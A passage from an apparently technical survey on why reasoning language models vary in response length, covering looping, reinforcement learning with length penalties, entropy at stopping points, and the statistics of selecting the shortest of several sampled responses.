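To test this mechanism, they trained small networks from scratch to find paths through a graph with five branches, using the same 30% probability of returning to the start. The networks looped heavily at low temperature and much less at higher temperatures. This experiment was controlled but used an artificial task. For real models, the evidence consists of a few example traces and the comparisons between students and teachers, which also differ in size. In one trace, QwQ-32B made progress on the problem after taking over just before its student began to loop.

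Raising the temperature removed most loops in the real models too, but the students still wrote longer responses than their teacher. The learning errors therefore seem to raise the average length even when no loop occurs. At the temperatures developers normally use, a model may loop on one run and not on the next, which also makes response lengths vary more for the same question.

### Reinforcement learning from different starting points

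Reinforcement learning can make responses grow quickly. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had already learned from the traces of OpenAI's o3-mini when Shrivastava and colleagues trained it with GRPO. Despite a length penalty in the reward, its training responses grew from 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 steps, on only 6,400 mathematics problems. Responses to test questions grew less. On AIME 2025, the average length rose from 10,900 to 14,800 tokens and accuracy rose from 64.2% to 72.4%. On the science questions in GPQA, responses became 62% longer, but accuracy rose by only half a point. Since the model trained only on mathematics in this phase, the longer science answers seem to be another habit that spread to questions where it helped little.

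Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that token weighting during training was partly responsible. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so a response of 10,000 tokens has the same total weight as one of 1,000. They used a common variant that gives every token the same weight, so a long correct response influences the model ten times as much as a correct response a tenth as long. They didn't test this explanation, but Wu and colleagues ran a relevant comparison on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Switching to equal weight per token made responses 23% longer on AIME 2024 and 26% longer on another mathematics contest, with slightly lower accuracy. Those runs also used their outlier method, so the effect could differ in size in ordinary GRPO.

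Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen responses, however. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, sampling 256 responses per question. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 9 to 14 points, but response length hardly changed, and the trained models used fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The 1.5B result is weaker evidence because that model's developers used a variant of GRPO designed to prevent length growth. Kim and colleagues trained the 3B model themselves. Both models are small and started without long reasoning traces, so the result may not carry over to larger models or to ones that already reason at length.

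Reinforcement learning can shorten the responses of distilled models even without a length penalty. In Wu and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 5,483 tokens on MATH-500, while DeepScaleR, the same model after further training with reinforcement learning, averaged 3,102 and was more accurate. Zhang and colleagues also saw responses shorten during reinforcement learning when the reward did not depend on length.

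The starting model may explain much of the difference. The R1-Distill models' correct responses tend to be shorter than their wrong ones, so rewarding correctness also favors short responses. The token limit during training probably matters too. DeepScaleR's training began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and a response cut off before it gives an answer earns no reward for correctness. Phi-4-reasoning could write about 31,000 tokens, so the limit would rarely have discouraged long responses. No experiment has varied these factors separately. Phi-4-reasoning's growth is also hard to explain by these factors alone, because after training its longer responses were also wrong more often.

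### Random choices that open a new branch

After training, random sampling determines which of a model's learned tendencies appear in each run. When a model reaches an answer, for example, it may sample a word that leads to a conclusion, such as "So", or one that reopens the question, such as "Wait". After "Wait", it examines a possible problem with its answer and reaches another point where it could stop.

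The October 2026 experiments in *Beyond the Opening* test an even earlier choice, the first token of the trace. The R1-Distill models usually begin with "Okay", "Alright", "First" or "To", and on GSM8K the traces that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" are much longer. The gap remained when the researchers made the models answer the same questions with each opening, so the opening affects length and isn't just a sign of a harder question.

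The researchers then took the first 200 tokens of existing traces, replaced only the first token and let the model continue. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens that followed on GSM8K. The first pair of columns covers traces that originally began with "Okay" or "Alright", and the second pair covers traces that originally began with "To" or "First".

| Model | Long opening, unchanged | Replaced with "To" | Short opening, unchanged | Replaced with "Okay" |
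|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 48 | 510 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 43 | 75 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 47 | 235 |

The other 199 tokens were the same in each comparison, so the opening must affect length other than through the text that immediately follows it. Replacing a long opening with "To" cut the remaining length by at least half and lowered accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points. The reverse swap had a large effect on the 1.5B model's length but changed the 7B model's by only about 30 tokens.

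To find out how the first token has this effect, the researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities under the two openings. Just 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. The researchers then blocked the model's attention to the first token at the positions where the predictions differed most. (A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when predicting the next one.) This shrank the gap in length between responses beginning with "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96%. Blocking attention at every third position had less effect, although it changed more positions.

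A choice like this widens the spread of lengths on a single question. Suppose a model begins half of its traces with each kind of opening, and traces average 1,500 tokens after one and 500 after the other, with a standard deviation of 300 in both cases. Across all traces, the mean is 1,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 583. If every trace began with the opening that leads to longer traces, the mean would rise to 1,500, but the standard deviation would fall to 300.

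### Uncertainty about when to stop

Choices near the end of a trace can have a similar effect. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, located them with entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. If token *v* has probability $p_v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's MATH-500 traces, the words that appeared most often where entropy was highest included "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check".

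Jiang and colleagues also compared correct responses to the same question. On all three contests they tested, the longer responses had a higher average entropy than the shortest one, by 0.03 to 0.07. Because the question is the same, its difficulty can't explain the difference. But this is still a correlation. Uncertainty may have made the responses longer, or the model may have run into trouble on those runs, which increased both its uncertainty and the length of its responses.

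In another test, they cut traces at points of high entropy and had the model answer from what was left. Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four saved 67.4% but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The text after the last high-entropy point was therefore mostly unnecessary, but the test doesn't show whether uncertainty caused the model to write it.

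Their mathematical model describes what would happen if it did. Suppose the basic solution takes $\ell_0$ tokens, each further check takes *c* tokens, and the model starts another check with probability *q* each time it could stop. The mean length is then the first expression below, and the same assumptions give the standard deviation in the second:

$$\operatorname{E}[L] = \ell_0 + c\,\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad \operatorname{SD}(L) = c\,\frac{\sqrt{q}}{1-q}$$

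The random checker at the start of this section has $\ell_0$ = 500, *c* = 400 and *q* = 0.8. If *q* fell to 0.5, the mean would drop by 57%, from 2,100 to 900 tokens, and the standard deviation by 68%, from about 1,800 to 570. Uncertainty about stopping therefore affects the spread proportionally more than the mean. The habit that Wu and colleagues describe would also increase the spread more than the mean if it makes another check more likely. It would raise the mean without widening the spread only if the model began making a consistent number of checks.

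Zhang and colleagues' work on small distilled models provides more direct evidence that the stopping decision controls length. When these models repeated a passage, the token that ends the response was among the five most likely candidates at the end of 87.5% of the repetitions, but the models didn't select it. Raising the probability of that token shortened responses by up to half while maintaining accuracy. Even a small increase in the chance of stopping can matter in a loop. If each repetition takes 100 tokens, the loop lasts 10,000 tokens on average when the model has a 1% chance of stopping after each repetition, and 2,000 when the chance is 5%.

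### A first guess that conflicts with the reasoning

A model may also keep checking because its reasoning disagrees with its initial guess. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this guess by having models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then compared these guesses with the model's answer after full reasoning. On three sets of questions, responses were 21% to 43% longer for the half where the guesses were further from the final answer.

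That comparison shows a correlation across questions. Dang and colleagues argue that difficulty doesn't explain it, because the models took about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer whether or not the guess was close. On AIME, however, they measured the numerical distance between guess and answer, which could be large simply because the answer was a large number.

Dang and colleagues therefore ran two interventions on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In the first, they deleted the question from the model's input as soon as the model reached an answer in its trace. This cut the reasoning after that point by 31% to 53%. On AIME 2024, the average response fell from 10,796 to 7,706 tokens, and accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one question. They take this as evidence that rereading the question revives the first guess. But without the question, the model also has less to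 check its answer against, which could shorten its response even if it had never made a guess.

The second intervention changes the guess itself. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on statements giving a right or wrong answer to questions about how many times a letter appears in a word. As a control, they fine-tuned it on statements about other words. When the original guess was close and they taught the model a wrong answer, responses averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 in the control. When the original guess was far off and they taught it the right answer, responses averaged 412 tokens, compared with 601 in the control.

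This is the best evidence that a conflicting guess causes extra reasoning, although it comes from a single simple task. The guess depends on the question and on what the model has learned, so it should be much the same on every run. A conflicting guess would therefore mainly raise the average length for particular questions and widen the spread between questions. It could also make repeated runs differ in length if the conflict makes another check more likely but not certain.

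### Attention in runaway traces

The longest responses may need a separate explanation, because repetition can sustain itself. Pipis and colleagues note that the more often a model has repeated a passage, the more confident it becomes in continuing it. A chance repetition can therefore grow to thousands of tokens.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, studied five models, including two R1-Distill models, and found that as a loop developed, attention shifted toward the text the model had just written. They provoked most of the loops with special inputs, such as questions with a missing premise. However, the paper's written definition of its main attention measure contradicts the formula, so its finer comparisons between types of reasoning are hard to interpret.

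They also trained a classifier to recognize excessive checking or looping from attention patterns and the length of the response so far. For questions with a missing premise, its estimated probability of either behavior reached 50% after about 450 tokens on average, while repetition began after about 4,450. This early warning is only a correlation, and the averages include only inputs that caused excessive checking or looping.

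To test whether attention helps cause loops, the researchers adjusted it toward the pattern measured in normal responses. The average share of looping responses fell from 37.0% to 27.2%, with a drop of 16 points in both R1-Distill models but only 2.4 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same or improved. Attention therefore seems to help keep loops going, but most loops continued despite the adjustment. The researchers had too few spontaneous loops to test whether the adjustment also works on those.

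## The mathematics of how much the spread allows

When a model's correct responses to the same question differ in length, a developer can train the model to write more like the short ones. How much this can shorten responses depends on how much shorter than average the short ones are and how often they occur. In reinforcement learning, it also depends on whether the reward distinguishes them from the rest.

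### The shortest of several responses

Suppose the lengths of a model's correct responses to a question follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected length of the shortest of *N* such responses is

$$\operatorname{E}[L_{\min}] = \mu - c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The constant $c_N$ is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the expected shortest response. It is 0.56 for two responses, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight, 1.539 for ten and 1.766 for 16. Dividing by the mean gives the fractional saving:

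$$\frac{\mu - \operatorname{E}[L_{\min}]}{\mu} = c_N \times \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

The saving is therefore $c_N$ times the coefficient of variation. If a model averages 4,000 tokens on a question with a standard deviation of 1,000, the shortest of 16 responses should have about 2,230 tokens, a saving of 44%.

Sampling more responses helps less and less. Going from 8 to 16 responses raises $c_N$ by 0.34, while going from 256 to 512 raises it by only 0.22, to 3.04. If a model's response lengths vary little, more sampling can't make up for the small spread. At a coefficient of variation of 7%, the shortest of 512 responses would be only 21% below the average.

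One round of selection could achieve at most these savings, and only if the model learned to make all its responses as short as the selected ones. Reinforcement learning can save more because it samples again from the changed model and selects again.

### Where the bell curve fails

A bell curve includes negative values, which are impossible for response lengths. With a coefficient of variation of 45%, it would give 1.3% of responses a negative length, and the formula would give a saving of 105% for the shortest of 64 responses.

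A log-normal distribution avoids this. The logarithm of the length follows a bell curve, so lengths are always positive and the distribution extends further toward long responses than toward short ones. For a coefficient of variation *v*, the variance of the logarithm is $\ln(1 + v^2)$. The table shows the savings under both assumptions. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues' averages for ordinary models ran from 7% to 45%, and GPT-5.2 varied by 24% on AIME questions, so the three rows cover much of the measured range.

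| Coefficient of variation | Bell curve, N = 10 | Bell curve, N = 16 | Log-normal, N = 10 | Log-normal, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 11% | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| 25% | 38% | 44% | 33% | 37% |
| 45% | 69% | 79% | 51% | 56% |

At 7% the choice hardly matters, but at 45% the bell curve promises far too much if lengths are really skewed.

Measurements from Arora and Zanette's *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) can test both versions. They sampled eight responses per question from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and kept the questions with at least one correct response. For each benchmark, they report the average coefficient of variation and how far the shortest response was below the mean. The last two columns show what the two distributions predict for the shortest of eight.

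| Benchmark | Coefficient of variation | Measured saving | Bell curve | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.7% | 43.7% | 51% | 41% |
| MATH-500 | 27.1% | 32.3% | 39% | 33% |
| AIME 2024 | 25.4% | 26.4% | 36% | 31% |

The log-normal predictions are close for the two easier benchmarks. Both predictions are too high for AIME, probably because many of the eight responses were wrong. Arora and Zanette define the mean and standard deviation over correct responses only, and the model answered AIME questions correctly 56% of the time. With four correct responses instead of eight, $c_N$ is 1.03 and the bell-curve prediction is 26%, which matches the measurement.

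The relative spread is largest on GSM8K, so Arora and Zanette conclude that the model wastes relatively more tokens on easy questions. The measurement supports only the narrower claim that the model's shortest responses to easy questions are proportionally further below its average length. Training can cut tokens by more than 44%. One of their models, trained with a length penalty, used 83% fewer tokens on GSM8K, though with lower accuracy.

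Direct tests of the distribution's shape also favor a skewed curve, although the results vary. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed *SmartThinker*, a training method that assumes bell curves. They sampled 64 responses to each question in OlympiadBench and kept the questions with at least 16 correct responses. Under the Shapiro-Wilk test, the lengths of the correct responses were compatible with a bell curve on only 27.7% of these questions. About 95% should pass if the lengths follow bell curves. Under the more lenient Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, 74.3% passed, and Hu and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable on that basis. Even on questions that failed the lenient test, the lengths of the correct responses nearly always had a single peak.

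Ordinary chat requests can produce much more skewed lengths. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) describes 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts. The average coefficient of variation was 1.09, well above Perez-Ramirez and colleagues' range, and the longest 10% of responses contained 35.7% of the tokens. A log-normal curve fitted the response lengths for 60.3% of prompts, while a log-*t* curve, which allows more very long responses, fitted them for 93.1%.

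The paper's explanation is that the chance of stopping varies between runs. Suppose each run has its own probability *p* of ending at each token, and the density of *p* near zero is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$. The chance that a response exceeds *n* tokens then falls in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$, much more slowly than under a bell curve. If $\alpha$ is 2 or less, the variance is infinite in theory, so the measured coefficient depends on the number of samples and the token limit.

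A large coefficient of variation can therefore come entirely from unusually long responses. In the earlier example of nine 500-token responses and one 15,000-token loop, always choosing the shortest would cut the average length by 74%, but only by avoiding the loop. The model would have no response shorter than the typical 500 tokens to learn from, so it makes sense to compare the shortest response with the median as well as the mean.

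A model can have two typical response lengths for the same question. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that small Llama and Phi models' token counts on individual GSM8K and MATH-500 problems closely follow a gamma distribution, another skewed curve, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct's have two peaks. The paper suggests that Qwen3-4B-Instruct sometimes recalls a memorized solution and sometimes works the problem out.

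No formula based on the mean and standard deviation works well in that case. Suppose a model uses a short method in 10% of its responses and a long one in the other 90%. The short responses average 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and the long ones average 3,000 with a standard deviation of 300. The coefficient of variation is 29%, and the bell curve predicts that the shortest of 16 responses will have about 1,330 tokens, a length this model would almost never write. In fact, 81% of groups of 16 would contain a response of around 500 tokens. In the other 19%, the shortest response would have about 2,470.

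### Keeping the shortest part of a group

A developer can also keep several short responses to each question instead of just one. If lengths follow a bell curve and the developer keeps the shortest fraction *p* of a large group, the average length of the responses kept is

$$\mu - \frac{\varphi(z_p)}{p}\,\sigma$$

where $z_p$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *p* of responses below it. The table shows how many standard deviations this average lies below the mean, with the resulting savings as illustrations.

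| Share kept | Standard deviations below the mean | Saving at 7% | Saving at 25% | Saving at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 0.42 | 3% | 11% | 19% |
| Half | 0.80 | 6% | 20% | 36% |
| One quarter | 1.27 | 9% | 32% | 57% |

Selecting from a small group shortens responses slightly less, because its shortest responses are less extreme. The shortest 4 of 16 responses average 1.20 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.27 for the shortest quarter of a very large group. Keeping four responses achieves about two thirds of the gain from keeping only the shortest, provides four times as many training examples, and makes the selection less dependent on one unusual response. The length of the shortest of eight responses has a standard deviation 0.61 times that of a single response. For a model with a mean of 4,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,000, the shortest length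 would have a standard deviation of about 600 tokens across groups of eight responses to the same question.

Selection also reduces the spread it depends on. If a model with a coefficient of variation of 25% learned to reproduce exactly the shorter half of its responses, its coefficient would drop to 19%, and a second round would save less than the first. Real training doesn't copy the selected responses exactly, and it can change the spread in other ways.

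### Rare short responses

A short correct response can only help if the model produces it while the developer is sampling. If such a response has probability *p*, the chance that it appears at least once among *N* samples is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

| Probability per response | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 99% |
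| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 40% |

A short response with a probability of 1% thus appears in only about 15% of groups of 16, a common group size in reinforcement learning. In the other 85%, the developer would see no evidence that the model can answer so briefly. If training returned to the same question ten times with an unchanged model, such a response would have an 80% chance of appearing at least once, but each attempt would require generating many long responses.

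On easy questions, the odds can be much better. On GSM8K, 8.37% of DeepSeekMath-7B's correct responses were less than half the average length for their question. If that share were the same for every question, 75% of groups of 16 correct responses would include at least one that short. The share probably varies, so some questions would almost always have a short example and others almost never.

### Minimal sufficient length

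As the number of samples grows, the shortest correct response can only get shorter or stay the same. In their paper on TRiMS, Bian and colleagues call the limit the minimal sufficient length. They set $l_i$ to the length of response *i* if it is correct and to 16,384 tokens if it is wrong, then define

$$L_k = \min(l_1, \dots, l_k), \qquad \mathcal{A} = \lim_{k \to \infty} L_k$$

The limit $\mathcal{A}$ exists because $L_k$ never rises and can't fall below zero. This proof is sound, but it doesn't show how large the limit is or how many samples it takes to get close to it.

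To estimate the expected shortest correct length, Bian and colleagues drew 512 responses to each of at least 50 problems per difficulty level from DeepScaleR, a training set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. They kept only problems that the model solved at least once in its first 16 attempts. At every difficulty level, the expected shortest correct length fell with more samples, then leveled off. They found the same pattern with four sampling settings and with models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The shortest correct response usually had no more than 4,096 tokens, or 2,048 for easy problems. Qwen3-4B produced longer responses, so they raised the upper limit to 8,192 tokens when they trained it.

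These curves are good evidence that models often have much shorter correct responses than their averages suggest, but weaker evidence of a true minimum. Even under a bell curve, which has no lower limit, the expected shortest length falls more and more slowly as the sample grows. With a coefficient of variation of 25%, doubling the sample from 256 to 512 would shorten the expected minimum by only about 5% of the average length, so the curve would look almost flat while still falling.

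The paper's pseudocode for calculating the curves also has an error. To find the expected length of the shortest of *k* responses drawn from a larger sample, it should multiply each gap between successive lengths by the chance that the shortest response lies beyond that gap, but it adds the chances without multiplying by the gaps. If a model gave two correct responses, of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, the expected length of one response would be 2,000 tokens, but the pseudocode gives 1,001.5. If the plotted curves come from this pseudocode, they start too low and understate the benefit of sampling more. The values at 512 samples would be off by only one token, so the finding about 4,096 tokens would still hold.

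A more basic difficulty is that the definition counts any response with the right final answer, including a lucky guess. Suppose a model guesses without reasoning in 1% of its responses to a question with four options. One response in 400 would then be a correct guess, and a sample of 512 would have a 72% chance of containing at least one, so the measured minimum would usually be the length of a guess. On an AIME question, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, guessing at the same rate would produce a correct guess only once in 100,000 responses. Such guesses would hardly affect a sample of 512, but they would still determine the limit that the minimum approaches as the number of samples grows.

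The limit also depends on the sampling settings. Three of Bian and colleagues' four settings use a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. Suppose a shortcut requires a token with a 4% probability, and one other token has the remaining 96%. With a top-p of 0.95, the model can never take the shortcut. The fourth setting uses a temperature of 0.6 and allows the 100 most likely tokens, so the model would take the shortcut about once in 200 attempts. The same model could therefore have two different minimal lengths for the same question. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies to a fixed prompt and a particular sampling distribution. It makes sense to treat the shortest of 512 responses as a description of what a model does under certain conditions, not as the amount of reasoning the question requires.

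*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) proposes a stricter minimum, called token complexity. Under this hypothesis, each question has a length threshold for a given model, and a response is correct if it is longer than the threshold and wrong if it is shorter, however the prompt asks for brevity. A rule based on these thresholds correctly classified more than 90% of responses for most of the models and benchmarks tested.

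For easy questions, however, high accuracy is weak evidence of a threshold. If a model answers a question correctly with 95% of the prompts, a threshold of zero classifies 95% of the responses correctly. The hypothesis also can't explain why the longest responses to a question are often wrong. Its evidence comes from changing the prompt, whereas minimal sufficient length concerns repeated responses to the same prompt, so the threshold and the minimal sufficient length could differ even for the same model and question.

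### Estimating the most accurate length

The shortest correct response may be a poor target for training. Hu and colleagues point out that it can be much shorter than the other correct responses by chance, so pushing a model toward it may lower accuracy. *SmartThinker* instead estimates the length at which a response is most likely to be correct.

The method assumes that the lengths of all responses to a question follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and that the lengths of the correct ones follow another with mean $\mu_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma_2$. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a response of length *l* is correct is proportional to the second curve divided by the first. If the correct responses vary less, this ratio peaks at

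$$l^{*} = \mu_2 + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}\,(\mu_2 - \mu_1)$$

For example, suppose all responses average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and the correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500. The estimated best length is then 3,714 tokens, which is below the average for correct responses because they are shorter on average than the rest.

If the correct responses vary more in length than the full group, the formula gives the length with the lowest accuracy instead of the highest, so *SmartThinker* uses the shortest response in the group as its target. If the two standard deviations are equal, accuracy either rises or falls steadily with length, and the target is the longest response if correct ones are longer on average and the shortest otherwise. The method penalizes only correct responses that exceed the target.

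The estimate is unstable when the two standard deviations are close. If the correct responses in the example had a standard deviation of 1,900 instead of 1,500, the formula would give −4,256 tokens, and the method would fall back on the shortest response. A standard deviation calculated from eight responses, the group size that Hu and colleagues use, is typically off by about a quarter, so jumps like this could be common.

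This approach is especially hard to apply to easy questions, because nearly all the responses are correct and the two curves almost coincide. The assumptions can even contradict each other. In the example, this happens if the model's accuracy is above 56%, because the curves would then imply more correct responses than total responses near the peak.

In practice, *SmartThinker* avoids the extreme case by weighting its penalty so that the longest correct response has an advantage of zero and no correct response has a negative advantage. The weight is proportional to the share of wrong responses in the group, so when every response is correct, the weight is zero and the group provides no training signal about length. Any shortening on questions that the model always solves therefore has to carry over from questions that it sometimes misses.

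### When a length cap teaches anything

Reinforcement learning can use the spread only if the reward separates short responses from long ones. The simplest such reward is a cap, which gives 1 to a correct answer within *L* tokens and 0 to everything else. Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), whose *SIRI* method alternately lowers and raises the cap, note that this works only if a group contains a correct response below the cap and other responses above it. GRPO then raises the probability of the short correct response and lowers that of the longer ones.

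Suppose all 16 responses in a group are correct and four fit under the cap. Those four each have an advantage of +1.73, and the other 12 each have −0.58. If all 16 fit or none do, the group gives no signal. The table shows how often such a group would give a signal, assuming response lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 4,000 tokens.

| Cap in tokens | Coefficient of variation 25% | Coefficient of variation 7% |
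|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 31% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 94% | 0.3% |
| 4,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 5,000 | 94% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 | 31% | 0% |

A length cap close to the average works even when response lengths vary little, but a developer would then have to lower it in small steps as the responses get shorter. A model whose lengths vary more can learn from a cap far below its average.

A cap that is too low treats a long correct response exactly like a wrong one, so few responses may earn any reward. Early in the training of TRiMS, more than half of the groups had no successful response, so Bian and colleagues discarded groups in which every reward was the same. They also adjusted the cap to each group, using 2,048 tokens if the group had a correct response shorter than that and 4,096 otherwise. Below 2,048 tokens, the reward no longer favors shorter responses, and the trained model did not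 shorten its responses further on problems whose estimated minimum length was already below 2,048.

When only one of 16 responses succeeds, GRPO gives it a very large advantage. Bian and colleagues measured a maximum advantage of 3.75 in their training runs. They reduced the maximum to 1.88 by dividing by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole training batch instead of the group of 16. This limits how strongly one unusual response, possibly a lucky guess, can change the model.

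### Penalties that adjust to the group

A length penalty can give every correct response a different reward, so it doesn't need a cap in the right place. To allow for harder questions that take more tokens, developers often measure length relative to the other responses in the group. Arora and Zanette give a correct response of length *l* the reward

$$r = 1 - \alpha\, S\!\left(\frac{l - \mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad S(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

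where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses to that question, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. Wrong responses earn 0. Because *S* always lies between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is less than 1, even a very long correct response earns more than a wrong one.

If all the responses have the same length, the standard deviation in the denominator is zero. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty but adds 0.00001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so equal lengths give no length signal.

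The constant is too small, however, to stop the penalty from exaggerating tiny differences in length. Suppose half of a group's responses have 1,000 tokens and the other half have 1,002. The standard deviation is 1, so the short responses are one standard deviation below the mean and the long ones are one above it. The penalty treats this two-token difference almost exactly like a difference between 500 and 1,500 tokens. On questions where the model's response length barely varies, training would push it toward responses that are shorter by a meaningless amount.

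GRPO's own division by the standard deviation of the rewards has a similar effect. In a group of correct responses with penalties $s_i$, each reward is $1 - \alpha s_i$, so the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(1 - \alpha s_i) - (1 - \alpha \bar s)}{\alpha\,\operatorname{std}(s)} = -\frac{s_i - \bar s}{\operatorname{std}(s)}$$

The weight $\alpha$ cancels, so a developer who reduces the penalty from 0.4 to 0.05 to protect accuracy changes nothing in these groups. Arora and Zanette illustrate this with rewards spread evenly between $1 - \alpha$ and 1, for which the shortest response always has an advantage of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. When they tried this normalization, response lengths fell rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply.

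A single wrong response can greatly weaken the pressure to shorten. Suppose four responses in a group of eight are short, four are long and all are correct. With any positive weight $\alpha$, the short ones have an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, a gap of 2. If one of the long responses is wrong and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the short correct responses have an advantage of 0.44 and the long correct ones 0.29. The gap is only 0.15 because the difference between right and wrong accounts for most of the variation in reward. Pressure to shorten is therefore strongest on questions the model always answers correctly. Those questions may be the safest place to apply it, but the developer can't use $\alpha$ to control its strength there.

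Arora and Zanette avoid the cancellation by subtracting the average reward of the other responses without dividing by the standard deviation. In the all-correct example, the advantages are then about ±0.03 with a weight of 0.1 and ±0.11 with a weight of 0.4. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines the same penalty with this form of advantage, so the weight still affects the size of the advantages. But the penalty still standardizes lengths, so tiny differences in length can have as much influence as large ones.

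### Conditions for learning from short responses

A method that relies on a model's own short responses works only if correct responses to the same question vary in length. A wide spread across questions doesn't help, and neither does a spread that comes only from wrong answers or loops. If the lengths of correct responses vary by 7%, selecting the shortest of 16 can save about 12% in one round, however many tokens the model wastes in each response.

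The short responses also have to be common enough for the developer to sample. A group of 16 usually includes a response that occurs 10% of the time, but usually not one that occurs 1% of the time. For reinforcement learning, the reward must also depend on the difference in length, either through a suitably placed cap or through a penalty that still applies when all the answers are correct.

Finally, the short responses have to be sound, reaching the answer by a method that would work again. Selecting the shortest correct responses can greatly increase the share that are unsound. Suppose correct guesses make up 1% of a model's responses to a question and are shorter than all its reasoned ones. Choosing the shortest correct response from each group of 16 would select a guess 15% of the time. Keeping the shortest four correct responses would reduce the share of guesses to about 4%, assuming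 each group has at least four.

Drawing more samples makes it easier to find both short responses that are rare but sound and rare guesses. With 512 samples, the shortest correct response in this example would almost always be a guess.

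## Selecting the shortest of several responses

The most direct way to use the variation in response length is to sample a fixed number of responses to a question and pick a short one. A developer can do this every time a user asks a question, or once to build a training set.

### Stopping when the first responses finish

Hassid and colleagues select short responses at answer time with a method they call short-m@k. The model starts *k* responses to the same question in parallel. Once *m* reasoning traces are complete, the software stops the rest and takes a majority vote among the *m* answers. If the vote is tied, the answer with the shortest trace wins. With *m* = 1, the first answer is final.

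If $L_{(1)} \le L_{(2)} \le \dots \le L_{(k)}$ are the lengths the traces would have had, the model generates this many reasoning tokens in total:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{m} L_{(i)} + (k - m)\,L_{(m)}$$

The second term is the number of tokens generated in the responses that the software abandons. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of five responses with 900, 1,100, 2,000, 2,300 and 3,700 tokens. The last column gives the length of the trace that the user waits for.

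| Method | Tokens generated | Tokens until the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One response, on average | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Majority vote among all five | 10,000 | 3,700 |
| short-3@5 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| short-1@5 | 4,500 | 900 |

Compared with a full majority vote, short-m@k saves both computation and waiting time. The short-1@k version is also faster than generating a single response, but it usually uses more computation. It would use less only if the shortest response were less than 1/*k* of the average length. On contest mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's shortest trace out of 20 is about half the average length, so running 20 responses until the first one finished would take about 116,000 tokens. That is half as many as finishing all 20 would take, but ten times as many as answering once.

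Hassid and colleagues compared the methods with up to ten responses per question. On the mathematics contests, short-1@k was more accurate than majority voting when *k* was small, but became less accurate than majority voting in three of the four main models as *k* grew. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, short-1@k did better up to a total of about 45,000 reasoning tokens per question. short-3@k did better than majority voting at every token budget and in nearly every comparison with equal *k*. With five responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it was also 33% faster.

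The gain in accuracy depends on how often a model's long responses are wrong. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 57.8% of the contest problems with the shortest of 20 traces and 41.7% with a random one. The 32B version and QwQ-32B gained only a few percentage points. QwQ-32B was also the only model whose accuracy with short-1@k fell slightly as *k* increased. Zhai and colleagues describe the long responses of QwQ and Qwen3 as idle rather than wrong. If so, stopping early would save these models tokens without making them much more accurate.

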